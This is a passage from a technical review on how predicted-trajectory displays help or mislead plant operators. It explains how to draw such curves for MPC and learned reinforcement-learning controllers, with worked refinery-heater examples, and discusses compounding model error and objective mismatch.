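| Losing trust after visible misses | One operator at the batch kettle | Students in two tasks |

**False reassurance** is probably the most dangerous effect of a wrong prediction. An operator sees a curve that stays inside its limit and leaves the plant alone, although an unmeasured disturbance will push the variable over the limit. Most of Goillau's students didn't realise when larger disturbances had made the predictions less reliable, which is some reason for concern. But they kept adjusting the controls and soon saw the result of each move. An operator who relies on a reassuring curve may do nothing for half an hour, and none of these studies deliberately tested this.

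Removing the curve would not necessarily make operators safer, because they would still have to guess where the plant was going, and Warner's students guessed less accurately the further ahead they had to look. The curve is dangerous when it leads an operator to ignore a warning they would otherwise have acted on. To find those cases, an experiment has to include failures that appear in the raw measurements but not in the prediction.

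The evidence for **needless intervention** is clearer. Rouse asked people to guide a simulated aircraft towards a runway by giving speed and heading instructions to someone acting as the pilot. They did worse with a 40-second prediction than with a 20-second one. According to Goillau, they wasted time correcting errors far ahead that would never have occurred. Goillau warns that the arrangement was unusual because the instructions passed through another person.

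An MPC operator may be even more tempted to intervene if the console shows only the free prediction, which can cross a limit even when the controller has already planned moves to prevent it. If the operator also cuts the fuel or tightens the limit, the controller has to respond to two changes instead of one. This is an inference, since Rouse's participants were not supervising an automatic controller.

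Hand-control experiments can't detect whether operators mistake a controller's plan for a forecast, because people who move the control themselves know that the predicted path depends on what they do next. When an MPC plans the moves, the operator may not realise that a predicted curve returning to its limit includes fuel cuts that the controller has yet to make. If the operator then switches the controller off, it won't make the cuts that the predicted recovery depends on.

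Operators can also make the opposite mistake. Warner points out that a one-minute prediction with a fixed control setting can be unrealistic, and perhaps misleading, if the task requires many control changes in that minute. An operator who mistakes a free prediction for the expected future will think the plant is in more trouble than it is. Labels such as "if the controller stops moving" and "if the controller completes its plan" would probably help more than the single label "predicted".

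Operators may look less at measurements when they have a predicted trajectory, but the evidence is only suggestive. With the exact predictor, Goillau's students described the task as watching the end of the predicted curve and keeping it inside the limits. They no longer had to anticipate the pointer's movement. Goillau recorded which of the two meters each student selected, but not whether the student was looking at the pointer or the curve.

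An operator who looks away from the measurement could miss a frozen thermometer or a sudden change that the model did not predict. A display shows the prediction partly so that operators will pay attention to it, but this becomes a problem if they stop comparing it with what happens. None of these experiments tested whether showing recent measurements on the same plot as the predicted curve prevents this.

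There is some evidence that operators **lose trust** in a prediction display when its predictions are poor. One experienced operator using the pH recorder grew disillusioned when the 30-second pen drifted, and eventually gave up on it. The students at the simulated reactor also disliked the extrapolation that swung about, and one coped by mentally drawing a line through the middle of the swings. Their distrust was reasonable, because the predictions were inaccurate.

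Operators can also trust a display less than it deserves. Those with temperature pens thought little of them, yet their profits rose. Goillau notes that the laboratory had already tried several other aids on these operators, who had become somewhat cynical about any kind of assistance. An MPC's operators may have a similar history with the controller itself, so their opinion of a new curve will partly reflect how well the controller has behaved.

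## Ways to draw a predicted curve for a learned controller

In those experiments, the operator already had a prediction to use. With a learned controller, the engineer first has to find out whether one exists. Some learned controllers plan with a model at every step, much as an MPC does. Others keep only a policy, so the engineer has to find or fit a model before drawing a curve.

| Controller or method | Source of the curve | Did the curve help choose the move? | Units | Future disturbances |
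|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a learned model | The plan just computed | Yes, up to its horizon | Plant units or an internal state | Typical of the training data, unless the model takes them as inputs |
| Policy trained inside a learned model | The policy run through that model | No, but the model shaped the policy | Plant units or an internal state | The same |
| Model-free policy | The policy run through a separate model | No | Usually plant units | Whatever the engineer enters |
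| Direct predictor | A network that predicts outcomes | Usually no | Any chosen quantity, often reward | Averaged over the training data |

### A rollout on the heater

Let x be the small heater's outlet temperature in °C above target, and u the fuel flow in percent above the level that holds the target. The model from earlier, with one more decimal place, is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.607 xₜ + 0.787 uₜ,

where each step lasts 5 minutes. Suppose training has produced the policy u = −0.4x. A real policy would be more complicated, but the display would run it in the same way.

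The outlet starts 4 °C above target. The policy gives a fuel level of −0.4 × 4 = −1.60%, and the model then gives 0.607 × 4 − 0.787 × 1.60 = 1.17 °C. The display feeds 1.17 °C back to the policy as if it were a measurement and repeats the calculation.

| Time | Outlet above target (°C) | Fuel level (%) | Fuel move (%) | Outlet if the fuel stays at 0% (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.00 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 4.00 |
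| 5 minutes | 1.17 | −0.47 | +1.13 | 2.43 |
| 10 minutes | 0.34 | −0.14 | +0.33 | 1.47 |
| 15 minutes | 0.10 | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.89 |

The same loop produces the temperatures and the fuel levels, so the display can read off the move plan without any further calculation.

The last column is the free prediction before the first move. Computing it requires a separate loop that holds the fuel constant, and it changes as soon as the controller acts. If the operator switches the controller off just after the first cut, the fuel stays at −1.60% and the outlet settles 3.2 °C below target, which the rollout does not show.

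The display has to simulate everything between the policy and the valve. If the plant's software limits fuel moves to 0.5% per step, the outlet will be 2.03 °C above target after 5 minutes, but a rollout without that limit will wrongly show it 1.17 °C above. If the policy uses the last half hour of temperatures, the display also has to add each predicted temperature to that history and drop the oldest one.

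### What the rollout assumes about disturbances

The loop above contains no disturbance. Suppose the incoming oil becomes warm enough to raise the outlet by 1 °C if the fuel doesn't change. This adds 0.393 °C at every step, and the outlet goes to 1.56, 0.85 and 0.64 °C above target. It settles 0.56 °C above target because this policy cuts fuel only while the outlet is too hot.

Restarting the rollout at each new measurement doesn't solve the problem. After 5 minutes the new curve would start at 1.56 °C but still fall to zero. The gap between the measured 1.56 °C and the predicted 1.17 °C gives the size of the disturbance. If the display adds that gap inside the loop at every step, the curve settles at the right value. A learned controller's display therefore needs a disturbance estimate just as an MPC does, even if the policy works well without one.

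Some disturbances vary too much to be treated as constant in a prediction. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, studied policies that control internet traffic and video streaming, where the result of a move depends on future network conditions that nobody can model well. They ran the policy against past network records and got better predictions when they picked a record from a group similar to present conditions than when they picked one at random. An engineer could replay past changes in the temperature of the incoming oil in the same way. If the policy takes the target as an input, the engineer would also have to decide which future targets to assume.

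### Random policies and ensembles

Many RL policies choose moves partly at random. Suppose the heater's policy draws its fuel level from a normal distribution with mean −0.4x and standard deviation 0.5%. The outlet temperature after 5 minutes will then vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.39 °C. Bumps in a single rollout come from these random draws and will change the next time the display runs the loop.

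Averaging many rollouts removes the bumps and, for this linear heater, gives back the original curve. The average can mislead when the policy has two quite different options. If half the rollouts raise the outlet temperature by 2 °C and half lower it by 2 °C, the average is a flat line that the plant will never follow, so the display should draw several paths instead. If the controller at the plant always uses the centre of the bell curve, the rollout should too.

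The model's predictions can also be uncertain. One way to handle this is to use an ensemble, a group of models fitted to slightly different samples of the same data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses five neural networks in a method called PETS. Each network predicts a range of next states, which accounts for randomness in the plant. Disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data.

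To predict further ahead, PETS makes many copies of the present state, called particles, and steps each one forward by random sampling. Depending on the version, a particle either switches to a randomly chosen network at every step or keeps the same network throughout. Keeping the same network is probably better for a display, because a real heater's gain doesn't change every 5 minutes. With switching, a network whose gain is too high may follow one whose gain is too low, and their errors partly cancel.

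The width of the band also depends on whether the moves can respond to the predictions. Suppose one model of the heater has a gain of 1.5 °C per 1% of fuel and another has a gain of 2.5. If the policy chooses each move from the predicted state, the two curves are at 0.20 and 0.04 °C after 15 minutes. If both models get the fixed sequence of fuel levels from the table, the curves are at 0.30 and −0.10 °C, more than twice as far apart. PETS gives every particle the same sequence of moves, so its band leaves out the corrections that replanning would make. An operator might read the band as the range in which the plant will end up, but the actual range will probably be narrower.

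### Controllers that plan with a learned model

PETS is a form of MPC. At each step it tries many sequences of moves, runs particles through the networks and averages the predicted reward for each sequence. It then samples new sequences near those that scored well. After several rounds, the best sequence becomes its move plan. The networks predict the measured state directly, so a display can draw the particles for the chosen sequence in plant units. PETS uses those particles to choose its move, just as other MPCs use their predictions.

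More recent planners often look only a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate for everything later. The best-known is TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 simulated tasks, mostly walking and handling objects. An encoder turns the observation into an internal state z, and a dynamics model predicts how each move would change it. The planner scores a sequence of H moves by

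Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ Q(z_H, a_H), with h running from 0 to H−1,

where R is the predicted reward at one step and Q is the terminal value, a learned estimate of all the reward from step H onwards.

The terminal value is a single number, so a display can't recover a curve from it. Suppose the heater's reward at each step is −x² and γ is 0.99. If the policy u = −0.4x takes over with the outlet 1.17 °C above or below target, the value is −1.49 either way. If H is three steps, the drawn curve ends after 15 minutes, although the planner may have chosen the move for its effect an hour later.

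A display can extend the curve past step H by running TD-MPC2's policy through the model. This policy normally generates some of the action sequences that the planner evaluates, and training uses it to estimate the terminal value. The planner doesn't calculate the extension when it chooses an action, so the display should draw it in a different style.

The controller may also depart from the plan at the first move. The planner ends with a bell curve for each future move, and TD-MPC2 picks the first move at random from that move's curve. If the curve is centred on a fuel move of −1.60% and the controller picks −1.45%, a display that plots only the centres will start with a move that never happened. The display should start with the move the controller sent.

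The textbook-style review *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD-MPC2 as still one of the strongest model-based methods for continuous control, but notes that robustness and reliability in deployment remain open problems. Most of TD-MPC2's successors keep the same structure. In *MODIP* (2026), some of the candidate plans come from a diffusion policy, a network that starts with a random sequence of moves and gradually removes the noise from it. The planner refines these plans along with random ones, so the display has to draw the final plan. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) also uses a policy to suggest some of the plans.

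*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lowers the terminal value when several learned estimates of it differ. The planner might therefore reject a plan with a better-looking curve because the estimates differ for what happens after the curve ends. A display could print the size of the penalty beside the curve, since the curve alone doesn't show why the planner rejected the plan.

In *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026), it is harder to say which curve the planner used, because the planner runs each plan through several dynamics models. It also scores the first move alone, then the first two, and so on up to all H moves, each time assuming that the policy takes over afterwards. The plan's final score is the average of these scores. With H = 4, the reward at the first step counts in all four scores and the reward at the fourth step in only one, so a display could reasonably draw the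 later steps more faintly.

The planner averages predicted rewards but not predicted states, so an average temperature line would show a quantity that played no part in the decision. Drawing one line for each dynamics model would be closer to the calculation. Evers and colleagues matched the final performance of an earlier planner, BMPC, with 57% fewer steps of experience on simulated robot tasks. This is good evidence that the averaging helps control, but it doesn't test whether any of the predicted paths are accurate forecasts.

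### Turning an internal state into a temperature

TD-MPC2's internal state is 512 numbers in the standard settings listed in *Dream-MPC* (2026), and none of them is a temperature. Many other methods include a decoder, a network that turns the internal state back into an observation, but TD-MPC2 does not. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) adds that decoding takes computing time and that much of an observation is irrelevant to control. These are good reasons when the observation is a camera image, but a heater has only a few measurements, so the computing time matters much less.

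An engineer can add a decoder after the controller has been trained. The encoder turns each observation in the plant's records into an internal state, and the decoder, a small network, learns to recover the outlet temperature from that state. The display then applies the decoder to the states in the plan. This works only if the internal state still contains the temperature. The controller's training keeps information that helps predict the next internal state, the reward and the value, so a temperature with little effect on any of them may be missing.

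A decoder can pass every test on recorded states and still draw an inaccurate predicted curve. Evers and colleagues explain that the reward and value networks in this family of methods learn from predicted internal states as well as encoded ones, so they learn to compensate for the dynamics model's errors. Suppose the model's 15-minute prediction always looks like a state 1 °C too hot. The value network can learn to allow for that, and the controller will still choose good moves. But a decoder trained only on encoded states will draw the outlet temperature 1 °C too high.

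The engineer can instead train the decoder on predicted states, pairing each with the temperature measured later. This should make the curve more accurate, but the decoder also corrects errors in the plan, so the curve is partly a separate forecast.

The planned moves are ordinary fuel moves, possibly scaled, so they need no decoder. A simpler display could draw them directly and feed them to a second model that predicts temperature in degrees. The fuel line would show the controller's actual plan, and the temperature line would show the second model's estimate of what that plan will do. The screen should label the temperature line as a separate model's estimate.

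### Policies trained inside a learned model

Some methods use a learned model to train a policy but never plan with the model at the plant. In MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an ensemble of models generates simulated experience for training the policy. Hansen and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as training a policy on rollouts from a model that can also generate observations. To draw a predicted curve for these controllers, the display has to run the policy in the saved model.

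The loop is the same as for the heater, except that a model with an internal state must also pass that state from each step to the next. The state may contain information about the past that the latest observation lacks. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes how such a model takes the current internal state and a move, and predicts the next internal state, the next observation and the reward. The display plots the predicted observation.

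The controller didn't use this curve to choose its present move, but the curve comes from the model the policy was trained on, so it is more informative about the controller than a rollout in an unrelated simulator. If the policy makes a strange move because the training model responded strangely to fuel, the rollout can show that response.

However, this rollout tends to overstate how well the controller will perform on the real plant. Suppose training in the small heater's model has produced the policy u = −0.771x, which brings the outlet to its target in one step. The rollout from 4 °C above target is 4, 0, 0, 0. If the real heater's gain is 3 °C per 1% of fuel instead of 2, the outlet falls to 1.21 °C below target and then rises to 0.37 °C above it. Training adjusted the policy until this model's predictions looked good, so a good rollout is weak evidence that the policy will work well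 on the real plant. An engineer can check by running the policy in a second model fitted to data that wasn't used for the first.

### Model-free policies and separate simulators

An engineer can run a model-free policy through the simulator used to train it. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for the quadruple tank, a standard process-control problem in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. Every 20 seconds, the policy takes in all four levels and the errors from the two setpoints, then adjusts the pump voltages to hold the levels in the two lower tanks.

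Kim and colleagues answer questions about the expected outcome of a move by running the policy forward in the simulator and plotting the future rewards. They chose this method because it works on a finished policy, whereas most methods that directly predict outcomes need extra training. They admit that a simulator may not be available for a real plant. A language model translates the user's question into the right calculation and describes the plots.

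A user can also run the same simulator to answer "what if" questions, as with the button in the MPC Elucidator. For example, the user can see what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds before the policy resumed control. The later part of the curve includes the policy's response to the change, which is useful to an operator thinking of taking over briefly.

A user can also ask for gentler control, and the software then moves each voltage only a fraction of the way from its last value to the one the policy chose. If the fraction is 0.3 and the policy keeps choosing 4 volts for a pump that starts at 2, the pump goes to 2.6 volts and then 3.02. In one example, the level in one lower tank was at first moving the wrong way, so a user asked for the opposite of the policy's moves. In simulation, this helped that tank but made the same problem worse in the other lower tank.

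These curves are in plant units and easy to read, but they are forecasts about the controller and played no part in its decision. They are post-hoc explanations, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the term, because they are produced after the policy has finished learning.

Without a simulator, an engineer has to fit a model to plant records, and records of a policy at work can be surprisingly uninformative. If the heater has always followed u = −0.4x, the data show only that the deviation shrinks to 0.292 of its value at each step. The correct model fits this perfectly, but so does

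xₜ₊₁ = 0.892 xₜ + 1.5 uₜ.

Both models give the same rollout under this policy. But with the fuel held at its resting level, the wrong model predicts 3.57, 3.18 and 2.84 °C, while the real outlet goes to 2.43, 1.47 and 0.89 °C. The display would therefore look accurate until someone switched the controller off. An engineer can distinguish the two models using records in which someone moved the fuel independently of the temperature, as in an ordinary plant test.

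### Predicting outcomes without a simulation

A network can also learn to predict a future outcome directly from the current state and move. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) starts from Q-learning, a common RL method that learns to estimate the total future reward after each possible move. This estimate is called the Q-value, and the controller picks the move with the highest one.

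Yau and colleagues show that Q-values alone can't reveal where a controller is heading. If two routes through a small maze each earn a reward of 2, the Q-value at the start is 2 for both, so it doesn't indicate which route the controller will take later. This limit applies only to explanations built from the values. An engineer who also has the policy and a simulator can still run the policy forward in the simulator to predict the route.

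Their solution is to learn a second quantity during training, a belief map H, which counts how often the controller should visit each state and move in future, with later visits counting for less. After a move from state s to state s′, the program updates the map by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, a′ is the best next move, and 1₍s,a₎ adds one visit to the present state and move. This copies the Q-value's update, with visits in place of rewards. In the simplest case, with a table of states and both quantities starting at zero, multiplying the visits by their rewards gives exactly the Q-value. With neural networks this guarantee no longer holds.

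A belief map can explain moves that an accurate simulation can't. In blackjack, a poorly trained controller was too quick to stop taking cards, and its belief map showed that it greatly overestimated the chance of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would have shown only that another card was fairly safe.

The map is much less useful as a curve, because it adds up visits over time. If the heater's states were temperature bands and γ = 0.9, a value of 0.48 for the band above the limit could mean a certain visit in seven steps or a 53% chance of one at the next step. An operator would need to respond very differently in each case.

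Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the timing. Their method learns a separate total for each horizon and then subtracts neighbouring totals. If Q_h is the total outcome up to step h, the expected outcome at that step is

O_h = (Q_h − Q_{h−1}) / γʰ.

In the heater example, let the outcome be the deviation and let γ be 1. Under the policy u = −0.4x, the totals over one, two, three and four steps from a start at 4 °C are 4.00, 5.17, 5.51 and 5.61. The first total and the differences between successive totals are 4, 1.17, 0.34 and 0.10 °C. This is the same curve as the rollout, obtained without a dynamics model. The method learns each total by adding the present outcome to the total from the next state over one fewer step. For example, the three-step total of 5.51 is the present 4 plus the two-step total of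 1.51 from a start at 1.17 °C.

The method can also predict the probability of an event, such as crossing 365 °C, at each future step. It can learn from records in which another controller chose the moves, so a display could compare the policy's move with an operator's alternative. The controller doesn't use the curve to choose its move, and the curve averages over the disturbances in the training data. The curve also doesn't show how outcomes at different steps are related. If the chance of being over the limit is 50% at step 5 and 50% at step 6, that could mean one violation lasting both steps or two shorter violations in different futures.

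Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel. Traffic makes its moves fail 10% of the time. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup at steps 4 and 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 and 10. With 9 units, they showed a visit to the gas station first, which is the kind of information an operator would want about a controller's strategy.

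Ruggeri and colleagues call the predictions accurate, and the average errors were tiny. But the largest errors in an event's probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the policy's own moves, and reached 0.78 for other moves. The errors were mostly underestimates, because every estimate starts at zero and each horizon's estimate is learned from the previous one. A display that used these estimates to warn of a limit violation would therefore tend to warn too late. The method avoids the rollout's compounding error, but errors in one horizon's estimate can still carry into the next. The taxi task also has a limited set of states and moves, and they leave continuous problems such as temperature control to future work.

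To predict rewards, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, retrain the network that chooses the move. Instead of a single Q-value for each move, it outputs the next N expected rewards and the expected sum of all later rewards. These add up to the Q-value, and the controller picks the move with the largest total. The controller therefore uses these predictions to make its decision, unlike the other direct predictions. This doesn't hold when the network is only used to train a separate policy, as in many methods for continuous control, because that policy chooses the move.

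In one example, a drone can go up for a single reward worth 3.26 after discounting, or down for a series of small ones worth 3.52 in total. The totals are close, but the separate rewards show that the two moves lead to very different futures. Each network output can cover several steps, so six outputs of five steps each can look 30 steps ahead without a huge network. Retrained controllers for Atari video games scored about as well as the originals, but retraining a plant controller produces a new one that engineers would have to test again.

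The predictions are in units of reward. With a reward of −x², the heater's series is −16, −1.37, −0.12 and −0.01. An operator could see that the error should be nearly gone in 10 minutes, but not whether the temperature started 4 °C above or below target, because both give the same numbers.

CrystalBox splits a policy's predicted future reward into its parts without changing the policy. Patel and colleagues run the trained policy on recorded network conditions and train a separate model to predict the future total for each part. For video streaming, the parts are picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. For the refinery heater, they might be product value, fuel cost and the penalty for leaving the 355 to 365 °C range. The display has a bar for each part but no curve, and it doesn't show when a violation would occur.

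On network records it had not trained on, CrystalBox predicted these totals more accurately than running the policy against sampled records, and took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampled runs. The sampled runs missed every long stall. They caught more of the large drops in quality than CrystalBox did, but also gave more false alarms. A bar like this could work as an alarm beside a rollout, since it can average over many possible disturbances while the rollout draws only a few. It still needs a simulator for training, so it doesn't help an engineer who has neither a simulator nor a fitted model.

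## How far ahead a learned model's rollout can be trusted

A rollout's accuracy depends on the learned model, which engineers usually test by how well it predicts the next step. But an operator reads the far end of the curve, which may be 25 or 60 steps away.

Suppose a plant variable is 10 units from its resting value. At each step, the deviation shrinks to 95% of its previous value, but the learned model predicts 97%.

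| Steps ahead | Plant | Model | Model's error | Persistence forecast's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.50 | 9.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7.74 | 8.59 | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 7.37 | 1.39 | 4.01 |
| 25 | 2.77 | 4.67 | 1.90 | 7.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 1.41 | 9.23 |

After one step the model's prediction is 2% too high, which most engineers would accept. After 25 steps it is 68% too high, because the rollout has applied the same slightly wrong factor 25 times. The error then shrinks, but only because the plant and the model both settle to the same resting value.

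Errors in timing can be larger. If each step is one minute, the plant's deviation falls below 5 units after 14 minutes, but the predicted curve doesn't fall below 5 until 23 minutes. The model is still much better than a persistence forecast, so the curve is worth drawing, as long as the operator doesn't rely on the 23-minute figure.

A tank level is harder to predict because it doesn't return to a resting value. It keeps 100% of a deviation from one step to the next. If the model keeps 102%, the error is again 0.2 units after one step, but it reaches 6.4 after 25 steps and 16.9 after 50, and keeps growing.

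Step-response MPC avoids this problem for variables that settle, because it calculates each future temperature directly from the moves. Its curve is still wrong if the coefficients are wrong.

### Measured error by horizon

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error grows in simulated systems with three variables. They varied the fraction of a deviation that each system kept per step, the equivalent of the 95% above. A neural network's error soon levelled off for clearly stable systems, but grew rapidly as the fraction approached 1.

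Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error levelled off. A model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network on these systems, since a stable system returns to rest by itself. A rollout that correctly ends at the resting value is therefore only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

Part of the error came from the experiment's design. The effect of a move changed at random from one run to the next, so no model could have learned it. When the researchers set the moves to zero, the error fell by a factor of about 100. The random effect had therefore caused far more error than the network's own mistakes, and unmeasured disturbances can do the same at a plant.

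More random noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 had little effect when the systems were equally stable. The most accurate type of model differed from system to system, so an engineer can't choose one based on someone else's results.

In another test, on data from a small flying robot, a model with longer time steps predicted better. Forecasting an hour of the heater's behavior takes 60 predictions at one-minute steps but 12 at five-minute steps. The longer step leaves fewer chances for error to build up, although it may miss a quick peak.

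Earlier work on MBPO, which trains a policy on simulated experience, dealt with compounding error by keeping rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) got their best results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. They found the model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts but not for 500-step ones, although training on 200-step rollouts worked less well than training on shorter ones.

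They also replayed the moves from a 450-step hopping sequence through the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out, and the regular up-and-down motion faded from the average. A display that drew only the average could make an oscillating plant seem to be calming down when the model could no longer predict the timing of the oscillations.

These step counts don't carry over to a heater, and theory is little help in setting a limit. Janner and colleagues derive a worst-case gap between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality. If the policy hasn't changed since the model was trained, the gap is at most

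2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward per step and ε measures the model's one-step error. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the formula allows a gap of 198 in a total that can't exceed 100. The guarantee is correct but useless at that setting.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version of MBPO that sets the length of each rollout based on the model's uncertainty. A display could similarly end or fade the predicted curve where the predictions of an ensemble of models begin to diverge. This would reveal errors caused by a lack of data, but not errors that all the models share.

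### Training for longer forecasts

An engineer can also train separate predictors for 1, 2, 3 and more steps ahead, so no predictor takes another's output as input. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when this helps for linear systems.

Rolling out a one-step model works better than using the separate predictors when the sensors measure the plant's whole state. With plenty of data, its remaining error is never larger than theirs, and they have many more parameters to estimate. The separate predictors are better if the sensors miss part of the state. In both cases, a one-step model trained on its errors over several steps performs somewhere between the two.

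Their example of the second case has one measured variable and one hidden variable that pushes it. On a heater, the hidden variable might be the temperature of the tube walls. On its own, each variable would retain 90% of a deviation per step, but the hidden one keeps pushing the measured one, so the reading barely changes between steps. A one-step model that uses only the latest reading learns to retain 99% of a deviation.

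That figure is best for forecasting one step ahead, but it forecasts poorly over many steps. If the reading is 10 units above average, the best forecast from that reading alone is about 2.6 units above average after 25 steps, whereas the rollout gives 7.6 even with unlimited training data. Collecting more of the same data would therefore not help, but adding recent readings and moves to the model's inputs might, because they contain information about the hidden variable.

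*Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the direct approach to nonlinear plants. Its error bound doesn't get worse with the length of the forecast, because the method learns the effect of a whole sequence of moves at once. But each recorded sequence provides effectively one training example. A day of one-minute data contains about 1,440 single steps but only 24 separate one-hour sequences, so a plant with few records may do better with a one-step model.

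### Good decisions from a poor forecast

More training data may also fail to improve the curve if the model is trained for a different aim. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that engineers usually train a dynamics model to predict the next state but judge the controller by its reward. They call this conflict objective mismatch.

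In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models for the cart-pole task, in which a controller moves a cart to balance a pole. On data that covered all possible states, higher model accuracy was not clearly associated with higher reward. The researchers then took one good model and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy score improved slightly.

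In that experiment, good predictions went with bad control. The opposite case is a bigger risk for a display, because operators may trust a controller that works well even though its predicted curve is wrong. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to reconcile accurate prediction with good control, some of which may make the curve less accurate. One remedy that Lambert and colleagues tried gives less weight to training data far from the best path. This helped the controller learn from small data sets, but it also devotes less of the model's capacity to the abnormal states where an operator would most want a forecast.

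MuZero plays Go, chess and video games by planning with a learned model. The model learns to predict rewards, the program's own choice of moves and the total future reward, but it isn't trained to predict the next state. With the heater's reward of −x², such a model could confuse a temperature above target with one equally far below it.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. In three simulated tasks, its predictions of total reward were almost exact over short horizons, then got steadily worse over the 5 or 10 steps used in training. Errors were also larger for sequences of moves that MuZero rarely chose. When the planner searched without favouring MuZero's usual moves, it failed completely in two of the three tasks. The same kind of search worked much better with the true rules in place of the learned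 model.

MuZero normally plays well because its policy keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. An operator with a "what if" button would ask about moves the controller wouldn't make, so the button could be least reliable when the operator is considering overruling the controller. He et al. warn that their results may not apply to methods with additional training objectives. TD-MPC2 is one such method, since it also trains its model to predict the next internal state.

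### Policies that exploit the model

When a planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, that prediction tends to be too optimistic. Suppose ten fuel plans would each leave the outlet 3 °C from its target, and the model's estimate of that distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 °C for each plan. The smallest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5 °C, so the planner will choose a plan that appears closer to target but is no better than the rest.

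Training a policy inside a model has a similar effect, as with the earlier heater policy that looked perfect in its own model. Researchers call this model exploitation. Training steers the policy towards actions whose results look better in the model than they would be in reality, so a model can predict recorded data well and still be wrong about the effects of the policy's actions.

This may not always happen. Janner and colleagues trained a policy with short rollouts on Hopper and found that its total rewards in the model and in the real task were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They credit the ensemble and the short rollouts, which gave the policy little opportunity to rely on the model's errors.

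That is a good reason not to assume every rollout is optimistic. But the evidence is about total reward, which can be correct even when the predictions of individual variables are wrong. A display may also run the model for an hour when training used only 15 steps, so the later part of the curve has not been checked in this way.

### What normal operation leaves out

A year of one-minute readings contains 525,600 rows. If the heater's outlet temperature was above its limit for two hours that year, only 120 of those rows cover that condition. A model with an average error of 0.1 °C in normal operation and 5 °C above the limit would have an overall average error of 0.101 °C. It would therefore get an excellent test score even though its predicted curve would be wrong when the operator had a serious problem.

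RL makes the shortage worse, because a controller that is learning collects most of its data on the way to its goal. In the 2020 cart-pole experiments, Lambert and colleagues trained models on such data and tested them on states from the whole range. The error on those states grew quickly as training continued. They contrast this with traditional system identification, in which engineers design moves to cover the plant's whole range before fitting a model.

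*Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (2026) follows the traditional method. It fits a neural network to data from a simulated four-tank process, driven with random-looking pump flows chosen to cover different levels and speeds of change. Few refineries would allow this kind of test on a working unit, so a model in such a study is probably more accurate than the same type of model would be if fitted to ordinary plant records.

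Training a model on more data from a narrow range can slightly improve its predictions outside that range. Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them as the policy changed. The error increased with the size of the change, but more slowly for models trained on more data. This is encouraging for small changes in a controller, but it doesn't cover a fouled tube or a different crude oil, which change the plant itself. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly accepts a model that fits only the controller's usual data for a single task, but not when the environment changes.

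Switching the controller off also takes the plant outside the usual data. In the earlier example, the two heater models differed only once the fuel stopped moving. Records of hours when operators ran the heater by hand are therefore valuable, and an engineer should be reluctant to discard them as untypical.

### The missing disturbance estimate

As the earlier example of warmer oil showed, a rollout can also fail with a perfect model of the plant if it leaves out a disturbance. Take the same heater and policy:

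xₜ₊₁ = 0.607 xₜ + 0.787 uₜ, with uₜ = −0.4 xₜ.

Now an unmeasured disturbance, such as richer fuel gas, adds 0.5 °C at every 5-minute step. The heater settles where the disturbance and the policy's correction balance, at

0.5 / (1 − 0.607 + 0.787 × 0.4) = 0.71 °C

above target, with the fuel at −0.28%. The outlet stays there, but the model knows nothing of the disturbance.

| Time ahead | Real outlet (°C above target) | Rollout with the policy on | Model's curve with the fuel held |
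|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 minutes | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 minutes | 0.71 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 15 minutes | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Eventually | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.57 |

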